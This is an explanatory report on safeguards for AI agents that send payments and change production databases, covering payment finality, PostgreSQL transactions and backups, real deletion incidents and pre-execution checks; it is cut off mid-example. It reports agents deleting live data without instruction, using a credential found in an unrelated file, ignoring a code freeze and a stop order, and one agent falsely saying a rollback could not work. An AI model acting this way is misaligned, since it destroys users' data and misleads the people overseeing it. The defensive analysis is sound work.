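# Safety and assurance of AI agents that execute financial transactions and change production databases

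## How agents move money and change data, and what assurance means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and issuing actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Companies now give agents tools that send payments, place trades and run commands against production databases, the live databases that customers and staff depend on. An agent with these tools acts on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. In 2026, for example, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Most of the methods for making such errors rare, and for recovering from those that still happen, come from banks and database administrators, who were losing money and records to faulty software and staff mistakes long before language models existed.

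### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which developers often call a harness, gives the model a list of tools and runs the ones it requests. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to another system, to fetch the newest invoice from that supplier. The harness runs the call and adds the invoice to the model's input text. The model then proposes a second call, "send payment", with an account number and an amount filled in. The harness passes that call to the bank and adds the bank's reply to the text. This process repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

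A model's proposal to "send payment" is only text until the harness forwards it, so a check on the agent's actions can run before that happens. Once the harness forwards the proposal, the agent's only information about the world is the tool's reply. If a bank replies "accepted", this confirms that the money was sent, but not that it went to the right place. An action that has the wrong effect without raising an error is a silent failure, and nothing in the loop prompts the model to look again after one.

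Developers therefore keep a trace, a record of the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and actions in a run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey ways to do this in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and point out that even a correct final answer doesn't show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. With payments, the agent's final message is even weaker evidence, because the bookkeeper would read "I have paid the invoice" even if the money had gone to a stranger.

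### A payment, from instruction to settlement

The bank receives the agent's tool call as a payment order, which is an instruction to make a payment. Authorisation is consent to that payment. Clearing covers sending the order between banks, matching their records and sometimes confirming the details. Settlement discharges the debt, usually by moving money between the two banks' accounts at a central bank. These definitions are close to those in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks. Some systems add up what the banks owe one another and settle only the difference at the end of a cycle, so hours may pass between clearing and settlement. Others settle each payment individually and immediately.

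FedNow, the instant payment service that the US Federal Reserve opened in 2023, belongs to the fast group. Before the launch the Federal Reserve, in *The FedNow Service Readiness Guide*, set out the course of one payment in ten steps:

1. The payer instructs their bank, which validates the payment by its own procedures. This step covers both initiation and authorisation.
2. The bank sends a payment message to FedNow.
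3. FedNow checks the message's format and applies its controls.
4. FedNow asks the recipient's bank whether it intends to accept. That bank should use the moment to look whether it holds an account for the recipient.
5. The recipient's bank answers yes.
6. The Federal Reserve debits one bank's account and credits the other's, which is settlement.
7. FedNow notifies both banks.
8. The recipient's bank makes the money available and tells its customer.
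9. The recipient's bank may confirm that it has posted the money to the account.
10. If it does, the payer's bank passes the news on.

Steps 2 to 6 must finish within 20 seconds, or the payment does not settle. An account number that belongs to nobody should fail at step 4, but one that belongs to the wrong person may well pass.

Whether the payer can still stop a payment depends on law as well as software. In the United States, the main rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also apply it to FedNow, with some exceptions. The New York version, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), lets the sender cancel if the notice reaches the bank in time for it to act before accepting the order. Broadly, a bank accepts an order by acting on it, for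 instance by sending its own order to the next institution in the chain. After that, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a payment system rule allows it, and a bank that has already sent its own order must cancel that one too.

Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the grounds become narrow. The sender must show one of the following:

- nobody authorised the order;
- it duplicated an earlier one;
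- it paid somebody who had no right to the money;
- it paid more than the recipient was due.

Even when there is a valid ground for cancelling a payment and an agreement to cancel it, the recipient's bank can recover the money from its customer only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. Unless a contract or system rule provides otherwise, the sender owes its own bank the cost of the attempt, including lawyers' fees.

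Some agent errors fit these grounds and others don't. An agent that pays one invoice twice has made a duplicate payment. But if an agent orders 400 chairs when its user wanted 40, and pays an honest shop the listed price, it has paid the right amount to a business entitled to it, and none of the four grounds appears to cover that.

Payment networks can have stricter rules than the general law. On the RTP network, a private American system for instant payments, nobody can cancel, reverse or recall a payment after acceptance, according to its operator, The Clearing House (2023). The sender's bank may still request a return of funds for any reason. The receiving bank must respond within ten banking days, except in cases of fraud or breach of warranty, but the rule does not require it to return the money. The Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021) describes plans for a similar request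 message in FedNow. The older ACH network, which moves payments in batches, has looser rules. After an erroneous file has settled, the originating bank has five banking days to get a reversing entry to the receiving bank.

Settlement finality is the point after which neither the sender nor its bank can revoke a payment. CPMI calls final settlement "a legally defined moment", so an engineer cannot identify it by watching the accounts. The right to revoke may also end before any money has moved. *Standard 8 Settlement*, from New Zealand's financial markets regulator, the FMA, requires operators to define both when settlement is final and when a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled payment. On an instant network, both moments come within seconds of the agent's tool call, too soon for a person to notice a mistake and cancel the payment.

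### A database change, from BEGIN to COMMIT

Databases let programs undo changes before making them permanent. PostgreSQL's *Transactions*, a tutorial page for a widely used open-source database, illustrates this with a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The bank's software must lower Alice's balance, raise Bob's, and correct the totals of their two branches, which takes four updates. The command BEGIN opens a transaction, and the updates that follow are provisional and invisible to other users. COMMIT makes all four permanent together, while ROLLBACK discards them. If the machine fails halfway, none of them takes effect, so Bob never gains money that Alice did not lose. A programmer can also set a savepoint inside the transaction and return to it. If they credit Bob when the money was for Wally, they can undo that one step, credit Wally and commit.

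ROLLBACK cannot undo a transaction after COMMIT. PostgreSQL writes a transaction's changes to disk before it reports success, so they survive a crash a moment later, even if they include a mistaken deletion.

Many commands are never provisional in any useful sense. According to PostgreSQL's reference page *BEGIN*, the database runs in autocommit mode without that command, so each successful statement commits by itself. If an agent sends a bare DELETE as a tool call, the deletion is permanent by the time the agent reads the reply. Adding BEGIN helps only if someone or something checks the result before the COMMIT, for example by comparing the number of deleted rows with the number expected. An agent that sends BEGIN, DELETE and COMMIT in a single call skips this check.

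Database teams add protection outside the transaction with staging copies and backups. A staging copy is a second database with the same structure, often holding invented data, where teams test a change before running it in production. It protects production only while the agent is actually connected to staging. A backup is a separate copy of the data that teams can restore after a loss.

A simple backup restores data to its state when the copy was made. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how to restore a database to a chosen moment after the backup. PostgreSQL logs every change to its data files. Administrators make a full copy of the files, called the base backup, and then continuously save the log to another location. If an agent deletes a table at 14:02 on Thursday, they can restore Sunday's base backup and replay the log up to 14:01 on Thursday.

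The method restores the entire cluster (all the databases that one server process manages), so orders placed after 14:02 are lost unless somebody saves and re-enters them. The archived log must be unbroken from the start of the base backup. PostgreSQL archives the log only in completed segments, normally of 16 megabytes, so on a system with little activity the latest changes may exist only on the production machine for a long time. The manual suggests forcing a new segment every minute or so. Replaying several days of changes can take a while. If the agent's credentials allow it to delete the archive, the company in effect has only one copy of its data.

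### What can come back

A company can restore committed data if a separate copy exists, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Once a payment settles, someone else holds the money, and the company can recover it only if the recipient returns it or the law takes it back. Although a bank's balances are also data, restoring last night's ledger from a backup would not retrieve a payment, because the other bank and the central bank have recorded the transfer in their own books. The restored ledger would just no longer match theirs.

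An agent that both makes payments and updates a database can leave the two inconsistent. Suppose it opens a database transaction, marks an invoice as paid, and calls the bank, which sends the money. A later statement in the transaction then fails, and the database rolls back. The rollback undoes the database changes but not the payment, so the invoice is marked unpaid again, and the next agent to read the list of open invoices may well pay it a second time.

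### Assurance and kinds of control

Assurance means the controls, tests and evidence that justify confidence that a system stays within acceptable risk. A company that makes nightly backups has a control, and if it restored one last month on a spare machine and counted the rows, it also has evidence that the control works. Management also has to decide what risk is acceptable. It might tolerate an occasional misdirected payment of $50, but none above $10,000.

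Controls differ in when they act. A preventive control acts in advance to stop a harmful action or limit its size. FedNow caps the value of each payment, and each bank may set a lower cap for itself. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) also list account activity thresholds among the fraud tools. For a database, the standard preventive control is least privilege, which means giving a credential only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that writes sales reports can have a login that allows it to read tables but not delete them.

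Detective controls find errors after they happen. Banks rely on reconciliation, which CPMI defines as verifying that two sets of records from two different entities match, for example by comparing a firm's list of payments with its bank statement. A database team might set an alarm to go off when far more rows than normal are deleted in an hour.

Corrective controls repair the damage, for example by requesting a return of funds from another bank or restoring a database to an earlier point in time.

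Detection helps only while the error can still be corrected. If a reconciliation on Friday morning reveals that an instant payment was misdirected on Thursday, the payment has been final for many hours, and the firm can only ask for the money back. An alarm that same morning about a deleted table still leaves time to restore it, provided the archive is intact. Safety therefore depends much more on prevention for instant payments.

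### Checks before execution and their errors

Here, a pre-execution check is any test between an agent's proposal of an action and its effect that can allow the action, refuse it or escalate it to somebody else. The term covers checks on a whole plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and checks on a single action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and divides the work into specification (turning a requirement into a precise rule), verification (deciding whether the agent's plan satisfies the rule) and enforcement (acting when it does not). The paper uses a narrower term, "pre-execution verification", only for checking the whole plan before its first action runs. It calls checking each action just before it runs "runtime verification" and examining the finished trace "post-hoc verification".

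The distinction still matters in practice. Suppose a company allows no payment above $1,000 and no more than $5,000 a day, and an agent plans to make ten payments of $900 in one day. A check on the whole plan would block it at the start. A check on each action that keeps a running total would allow five payments and block the sixth. A check on only the size of each payment would allow all ten. But an agent in the loop above often has no whole plan to check, because it chooses each tool call after reading the result of the previous one.

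Checks also differ in who or what does the judging:

- A deterministic check is fixed code or rules, and gives the same answer for the same input. It might refuse any payee who is not on an approved list, or any DELETE that does not name the rows to delete.
- In a model-based check a language model judges the proposed action. It can weigh things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice whose wording is unlike the supplier's earlier ones, but it may judge the same case differently on another day.
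- Human approval means that a person must consent before the action runs. A person can telephone the supplier. A person can also click "approve" on the fortieth request of the afternoon without reading it.

A deterministic check applies its rule reliably, but the rule itself may be wrong. Dantas and colleagues regard this as the field's bottleneck. Their survey cites a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and kept the meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases. Those models had a much harder task than a bank's programmer who enters a payment limit. The survey's numbers also warrant caution, because Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. When three of them repeated the literature search in September 2026, they recovered only 13 of the original 38 studies and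 found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed and all three judged eligible.

Every check can fail by letting through a harmful or wrong action, which is a missed error, or by blocking a correct one, which is a false refusal. Reporting only one of these is close to meaningless, since a check that refuses everything never misses an error. Dantas and colleagues prefer the safe success rate, which accounts for both. It is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without breaking the rule, so a check that refuses everything scores zero.

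Experiments have measured both errors for real checks, but this example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, of which five are wrong, and a check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones while refusing 1 per cent of the good ones. It stops four bad payments and lets one through. It also blocks about ten good ones, so about ten of the fourteen refusals that staff review are mistakes by the check. Staff who see that ratio every day will start to approve refused payments without examining them, and could approve the four bad ones too.

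## Agents that deleted production databases, 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent sent a valid command with a valid credential, and the hosting provider carried it out. No attacker was involved, and no machine malfunctioned. Several other deletions in 2025 and 2026 happened in much the same way, with an agent making a mistake and a badly configured permission, address or backup turning it into a loss.

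### PocketOS and Railway

The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted about 30 hours after the deletion. His company used Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with Railway, a hosting provider. By Crane's account, the deletion went like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it met a credential mismatch, meaning a login that did not fit the system it was for.
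2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database's files.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier.
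5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records from the payment processor Stripe. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. PocketOS expected to spend weeks reconciling the database with Stripe's records.

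Railway published its own account in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command and the token but disagrees with Crane about permissions, backups and recovery.

Crane wrote that users couldn't limit what a Railway token could do, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for one project or one environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited by project or environment, but the only limits he mentions on types of action are for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. If PocketOS needed a token to change domains on its live site, even one limited to the production environment might have been able to delete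 the production volume.

Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes the software behind this delay, and a reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* also says that grace periods existed before the incident. But the older API route that the agent used had no delay.

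Reports of how much data PocketOS lost differ mostly because they date from different times. Crane described three months of missing records while he was still waiting for Railway to say whether it could recover them, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* repeated that estimate. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back, which Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the offsite backups made the recovery possible.

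The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to both Crane's text and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Sources disagree about the agent's task, and this affects who was at fault. According to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was assigned to fix the credential mismatch, whereas Crane says it came across the mismatch while doing something else. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes a "routine infrastructure optimisation" in which the agent had received a Railway key and misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. If that were right, the agent would have carried out an authorised clean-up on the wrong target. But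 Crane's post contains no such instruction, and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Crane's version is better supported, although it comes from the injured party.

By that account, the agent made three errors. It tried to fix a problem by deleting a volume, it did not check what the volume held, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Railway had issued the token without clearly warning what it could do, had put no delay on deletions made through the API, and had let one command delete both the data and the customer's backups.

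### Replit and SaaStr

The best-known earlier case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds applications from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. By his public account, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The headline of *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

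The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have started over instead of restoring the data.

The agent therefore made two errors, running a destructive command during a freeze and giving a wrong report about recovery. The environment was also at fault because it let the agent change the live database while developing the application, so the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything.

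### Live databases in the place of test ones

In two deletions in July 2026, a production address stood where a test address belonged.

The AI Incident Database includes the first incident in *Production database servers*. On 13 July, Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate fake records for testing on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up, which emptied the users table and any tables that referred to it. The project's test database setting contained the live database's address. If the clean-up was part of the ordinary test procedure, a person who ran it would have lost the same data. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

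In the second case, the agent supplied the wrong address itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the case to 28 July and names the model as Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the Anthropic model used at PocketOS. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. Supabase hosted the database, and the project used a tool called Prisma to change its structure.

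The deletion followed from how Prisma compares two versions of a database. A migration is a file of commands that changes a database's structure, for example by adding a column, and a project keeps its past migrations in a folder. To work out what structure they produce, older versions of Prisma replay all of them in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Will Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma can often create this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one.

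Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (in English, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes an agent that ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated migrations folder. The reset deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for comparison pages, the user accounts and the reviews. Two tables were not recreated at all because the old migrations had never included them. The agent stopped and reported the loss within minutes. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

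According to Madden, since version 6.15 Prisma has refused to run the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person explicitly consents. Eleven days before the deletion, Prisma (2026) announced that it had extended this check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. But Prisma did not require consent to wipe a shadow database, which is part of the tool's normal work. A check that only looks for dangerous command names would probably have missed this command too, because the danger came from the database address.

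An agent can also misjudge which resources are disposable when part of the record is missing. Earlier in 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases from a written description. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* recounts that he forgot to upload the state file, which describes what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. He had the agent identify the duplicates and then uploaded the file, expecting the clean-up to continue. Instead, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" operation on everything the file described, including a second website with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data in about a day.

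Claude had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but Grigorev overruled it to save money and trouble. Claude later issued the command that caused the kind of harm it had warned about.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

An interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lasted for hours, though no report describes lost records. Amazon and its critics openly disagree about whether an AI agent caused it. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, adds that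 Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people. In this case Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and "not AI as the story claims". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In a similar reply carried by The Standard, Amazon called the event brief. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

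Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", saying that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made this error but pointed out that an agent made it this time. The two positions are compatible. The broad role explains why AWS's systems accepted the change, but not why Kiro proposed deleting the environment. Amazon sells Kiro and so has a reason to emphasize the role, and outsiders can't question the unnamed employees, so the public evidence doesn't show how much the role and Kiro's proposal each contributed.

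### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had acted. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this reply as a confession, and most press coverage repeated it. Futurism warned that his account relies heavily on the model's self-diagnosis.

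The model generates such an answer as a plausible continuation of the transcript, which by then contains the rules, the command, the bad result and the user's angry question. An apology is very likely to come next in such a transcript. The transcript doesn't record the computation that led to the command, so "I guessed" may describe that computation well, or it may just be what people usually write in that position.

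Some of the agent's reply can be checked against other evidence. The trace would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. The agent also quoted the rule it claimed to have broken, which bans destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. Crane's other project rules may have covered it, but the quoted text suggests a gap in the written ban rather than the violation the agent described.

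Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a sounder way to find a cause, because each step relies on evidence that another person can inspect. After an unexplained deletion, the investigators first considered the company's automated deployment system. They read every file that gave it access to the database and found that it could run only two Prisma commands, both safe. A successful run of one of them would also have filled a particular table, which was inconsistent with the state of the database. They therefore ruled the system out and turned to an agent session that had picked up the production credentials from a settings file. Without that file, the agent's command would have run against a local database and done no damage.

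### Written instructions and the reach of credentials

PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor adds its own in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor puts before the user's text. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". A written rule makes a forbidden tool call less likely, but it does not stop an ordinary harness from forwarding one. The hosting provider enforces permissions, so it refuses a request to delete a volume if the credential doesn't allow it, whatever the model has read or written.

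Crane cites another Cursor user, who in December 2025 typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. So this case also counts against the software around the model, since restrictions enforced in code can fail when that code has bugs.

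Warnings from tools can make matters worse. Madden points out that when some database tools block a risky command, the error message names the option that overrides the block. A person may stop at the words "data loss", but an agent trying to finish a task can take the message as instructions for its next step. He cites a request to add one field that ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed at production and the tool did not check for this.

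Even if a model almost always follows a rule, it will break it somewhere if enough people use it. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an agent breaks its rule against deletion in one session out of 10,000. A company that runs 200 sessions a day would see a violation about every 50 days, and a million daily sessions across many companies would produce about 100 violations a day. The number that destroy data depends on what the agent's credentials allow.

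Those credentials include ones the developer never deliberately gave the agent. At PocketOS, the agent found its token in an unrelated file, and in the Wisp case, the agent used whatever credentials the settings file contained. Kiro had the permissions of the engineer running it. If an agent can search a computer and run commands, least privilege has to cover every credential it can read.

### Did the model fail, or the infrastructure?

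Crane calls the loss of his data a failure by Cursor and Railway and puts off the question of the model's responsibility. Madden goes further, saying that such deletions in general "aren't really agent failures" but tool failures. He made this argument while introducing a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, so it suited his product. One way to test the argument is to ask what single change would have prevented each loss.

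| Case | A change in the agent's behaviour | A change in access or set-up |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Ask before deleting the volume | A token that cannot delete volumes |
| Replit | Observe the code freeze | No write access to the live database |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Check where the test address leads | A test address that leads to a test database |
| Claude Opus 5 | Use an empty database as the shadow | No production credential for the agent |
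| Kiro, on the Financial Times's account | Propose a smaller change | A narrower role for the engineer |

In every row, either a better model or a better set-up would probably have prevented the loss, so the test does not show that only one of the two failed.

Infrastructure changes are more reliable than changes in the model's behaviour, which is a reason to make them first. A change in behaviour has to work in every session, including those in which the model is wrong about which environment it is working in. A token without permission to delete volumes also blocks deletion requests from a careless employee, a faulty script or a later model. It works even when the agent has been given false information, such as the live address in Lemos's test settings.

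But blaming the infrastructure can excuse too much. PocketOS's token had been able to delete the volume since its creation, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that any of his staff ever used it that way. People who encounter a login problem in staging do not usually search unrelated files for a key and delete a disk. The agent caused a loss through a fault that had previously done no harm, and agents that act quickly and try unusual routes will find more such faults than people do. The changes in the right-hand column also require somebody to notice the fault beforehand. Crane says he did not know what the token could do, and Lemos presumably did not know where his test address led.

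A separate backup can protect data even if nobody predicted the particular mistake. A recent copy that the agent's credentials could not delete would have limited the loss in all four database cases in the table. It would not have prevented the rental firms' disruption on Saturday morning or the 13-hour disruption at AWS that the Financial Times's sources describe.

### Self-reports and missing counts

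Most of what is public about these cases comes from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted. His post quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive but also complains that the chief executive had not responded publicly, which suggests Crane wrote it in a hurry. Railway used its reply to promote its tools for agents. The Opus 5 case rests on an anonymous Reddit post, and the other two reports in the AI Incident Database describe the same event. No independent investigator appears to have published the full traces of any of the cases in the table.

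Dramatic cases are also more likely to become public. Reporters rarely cover a deletion that a company reverses in five minutes, and a company that loses data may prefer not to disclose it. Errors could therefore be more common, and typically less severe, than the published cases suggest.

Nobody has published a count of the sessions in which agents worked on production databases without harm. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that agents create 60 per cent of Supabase's new databases, which suggests that the number of such sessions is large. But creating a database is different from changing one that customers depend on, and we can't work out the number of sessions or the failure rate from the percentage. Ten deletions would be alarming if agents had run 10,000 sessions, but a much smaller problem for any one company if they had run 100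 million.

For the same reason, the cases cannot show which models are safer. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that older, weaker models had worked on the project without wiping the database. That is one person's experience with one project, and the earlier models may never have run a command that needed a shadow database.

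## How a database change is checked, run and undone

Suppose a company asks an agent to close its 40 dormant accounts, which it defines as those with no login since the start of 2021 and a balance of zero. The agent sends this statement to a PostgreSQL database:

```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE last_login < '2021-01-01' OR balance = 0;
```

The statement should use AND instead of OR. Of the company's 100,000 accounts, 200 have had no login since 2021 and 39,840 have a zero balance. Only 40 meet both conditions, but with OR the statement closes every account that meets either one, which is 40,000 accounts. The statement is valid SQL and raises no error, and without a BEGIN, PostgreSQL commits it immediately.

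The company is invented, but the controls that database administrators use to stop or reverse such a statement are real.

### Permissions and forbidden statements

A database role is a login with its own permissions. An administrator who follows least privilege might give the agent this one:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (status) ON accounts TO account_closer;
```

With this grant, the agent can read the accounts and change their status, but it can't delete a row, drop the table or alter a balance. The grant takes a minute to write, but someone has to work out what each task needs, and an agent whose role is too narrow will get stuck halfway through legitimate work. The faulty UPDATE still runs, because the role has to let the agent change account statuses.

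PostgreSQL policies can also limit which rows a role may change. If the administrator writes the definition of dormancy into a policy, the faulty statement closes only the 40 dormant accounts. But then a person has to write the correct condition for every task in advance, which is most of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how much least privilege helps. They gave small language models tasks with unannounced hazards on nine database systems and counted the trials in which a model permanently destroyed protected rows. The least-privilege roles, mostly built from the vendors' documentation, prevented the models from dropping tables but on most systems still let them delete rows. When the team recounted only the original rows, leaving out a backup copy of one table, the roles made almost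 no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems. They added this recount after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Larger models might also behave differently.

A narrow role also fails to limit an agent that can obtain a stronger one. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in an application table. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential.

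A program between the agent and the database can also parse each statement (break it into its grammatical parts) and refuse certain forms. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' plans against formal rules, gives typical examples: no DROP TABLE, DROP DATABASE or TRUNCATE (which empties a table), and no UPDATE or DELETE without a WHERE clause. These rules would stop an agent that forgot the condition from closing all 100,000 accounts. They would still allow the faulty statement, because it has a WHERE clause, and they would allow `WHERE true`, which matches every row.

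The rules in *Soteria* only search for words. They would accept a statement whose only WHERE is inside a comment, and block a harmless query that quotes a customer's message about DROP TABLE. A parser avoids both errors, but it must handle each database's SQL dialect. Checks like these take almost no time to run. Their main drawback is that they can block legitimate work, for instance when an agent has a good reason to empty a staging table every night.

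### Estimates and rehearsals

The text of a statement doesn't reveal how many rows it will change, but a database can estimate the number without running it. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command prints the query plan, the steps that would carry out the statement, with an estimated row count for each. The estimates come from statistics that PostgreSQL gathers by sampling the table. Suppose the statistics are accurate, with 0.2 per cent of logins before 2021 and 39.84 per cent of balances at zero. PostgreSQL normally treats two such conditions as independent, which gives:

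- with AND, 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.3984 ≈ 80 rows
- with OR, 100,000 × (0.002 + 0.3984 − 0.002 × 0.3984) ≈ 39,960 rows

The estimate for the correct statement is 80 rows, twice the actual 40, so a limit of 50 would block it. A limit of 500 would allow the correct statement and block the faulty one. Estimates can be much less accurate when the statistics are old or the two columns are closely related. A dry run can replace the estimate with an exact count by running `SELECT count(*)` with the same condition, but this may take minutes on a large table.

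Either number helps only if someone compares it with an expected number from another source, such as the 40 accounts in the request. If the agent gets the expected number by counting rows with its own faulty condition, both numbers will be 40,000 and the check will pass. The check also misses a statement that changes the right number of rows but the wrong ones, such as one that closes the 40 newest accounts instead of the 40 requested.

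In PostgreSQL, EXPLAIN shows the plan for a statement without running it, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement to time it. An agent that checks an UPDATE with EXPLAIN ANALYZE will therefore change the data unless it runs the command inside a transaction and rolls it back.

A rehearsal runs the statement on a copy of the database. Copying a large database in full is slow, so some products offer branches, which are named, writable versions of the database that share unchanged data with their parent and store only the differences. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) compares several designs. Neon, a PostgreSQL service, starts a branch at a position in the parent's log of changes and records the branch's later changes in a separate log. Dolt stores its tables as a tree of chunks identified by their contents, much as Git does, and can list the differences between two branches and merge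 the branches.

After the agent runs its UPDATE on a branch, a script can compare the branch with the parent and find 40,000 changed accounts. Employees can also look at which accounts changed, and might recognise customers who ordered something that morning. The rehearsal also runs any triggers, which are code that the database executes when rows change.

The branch holds real customers' data, so it needs the same protection as the original. PostgreSQL 18's fast cloning method requires the administrator to disconnect everyone from the original database while it runs. Neon cannot merge branches, according to Ang and colleagues, so the agent must run the statement again in production, where the data may have changed in the meantime. If software connected to the branch can reach the live email service, it may email 40,000 customers during a rehearsal to say that the company has closed their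 accounts.

### A limit inside the transaction

The harness can put the statement in a block that counts the changed rows before committing:

```sql
DO $$
DECLARE n integer;
BEGIN
  UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed'
  WHERE last_login < '2021-01-01' OR balance = 0;
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n > 50 THEN
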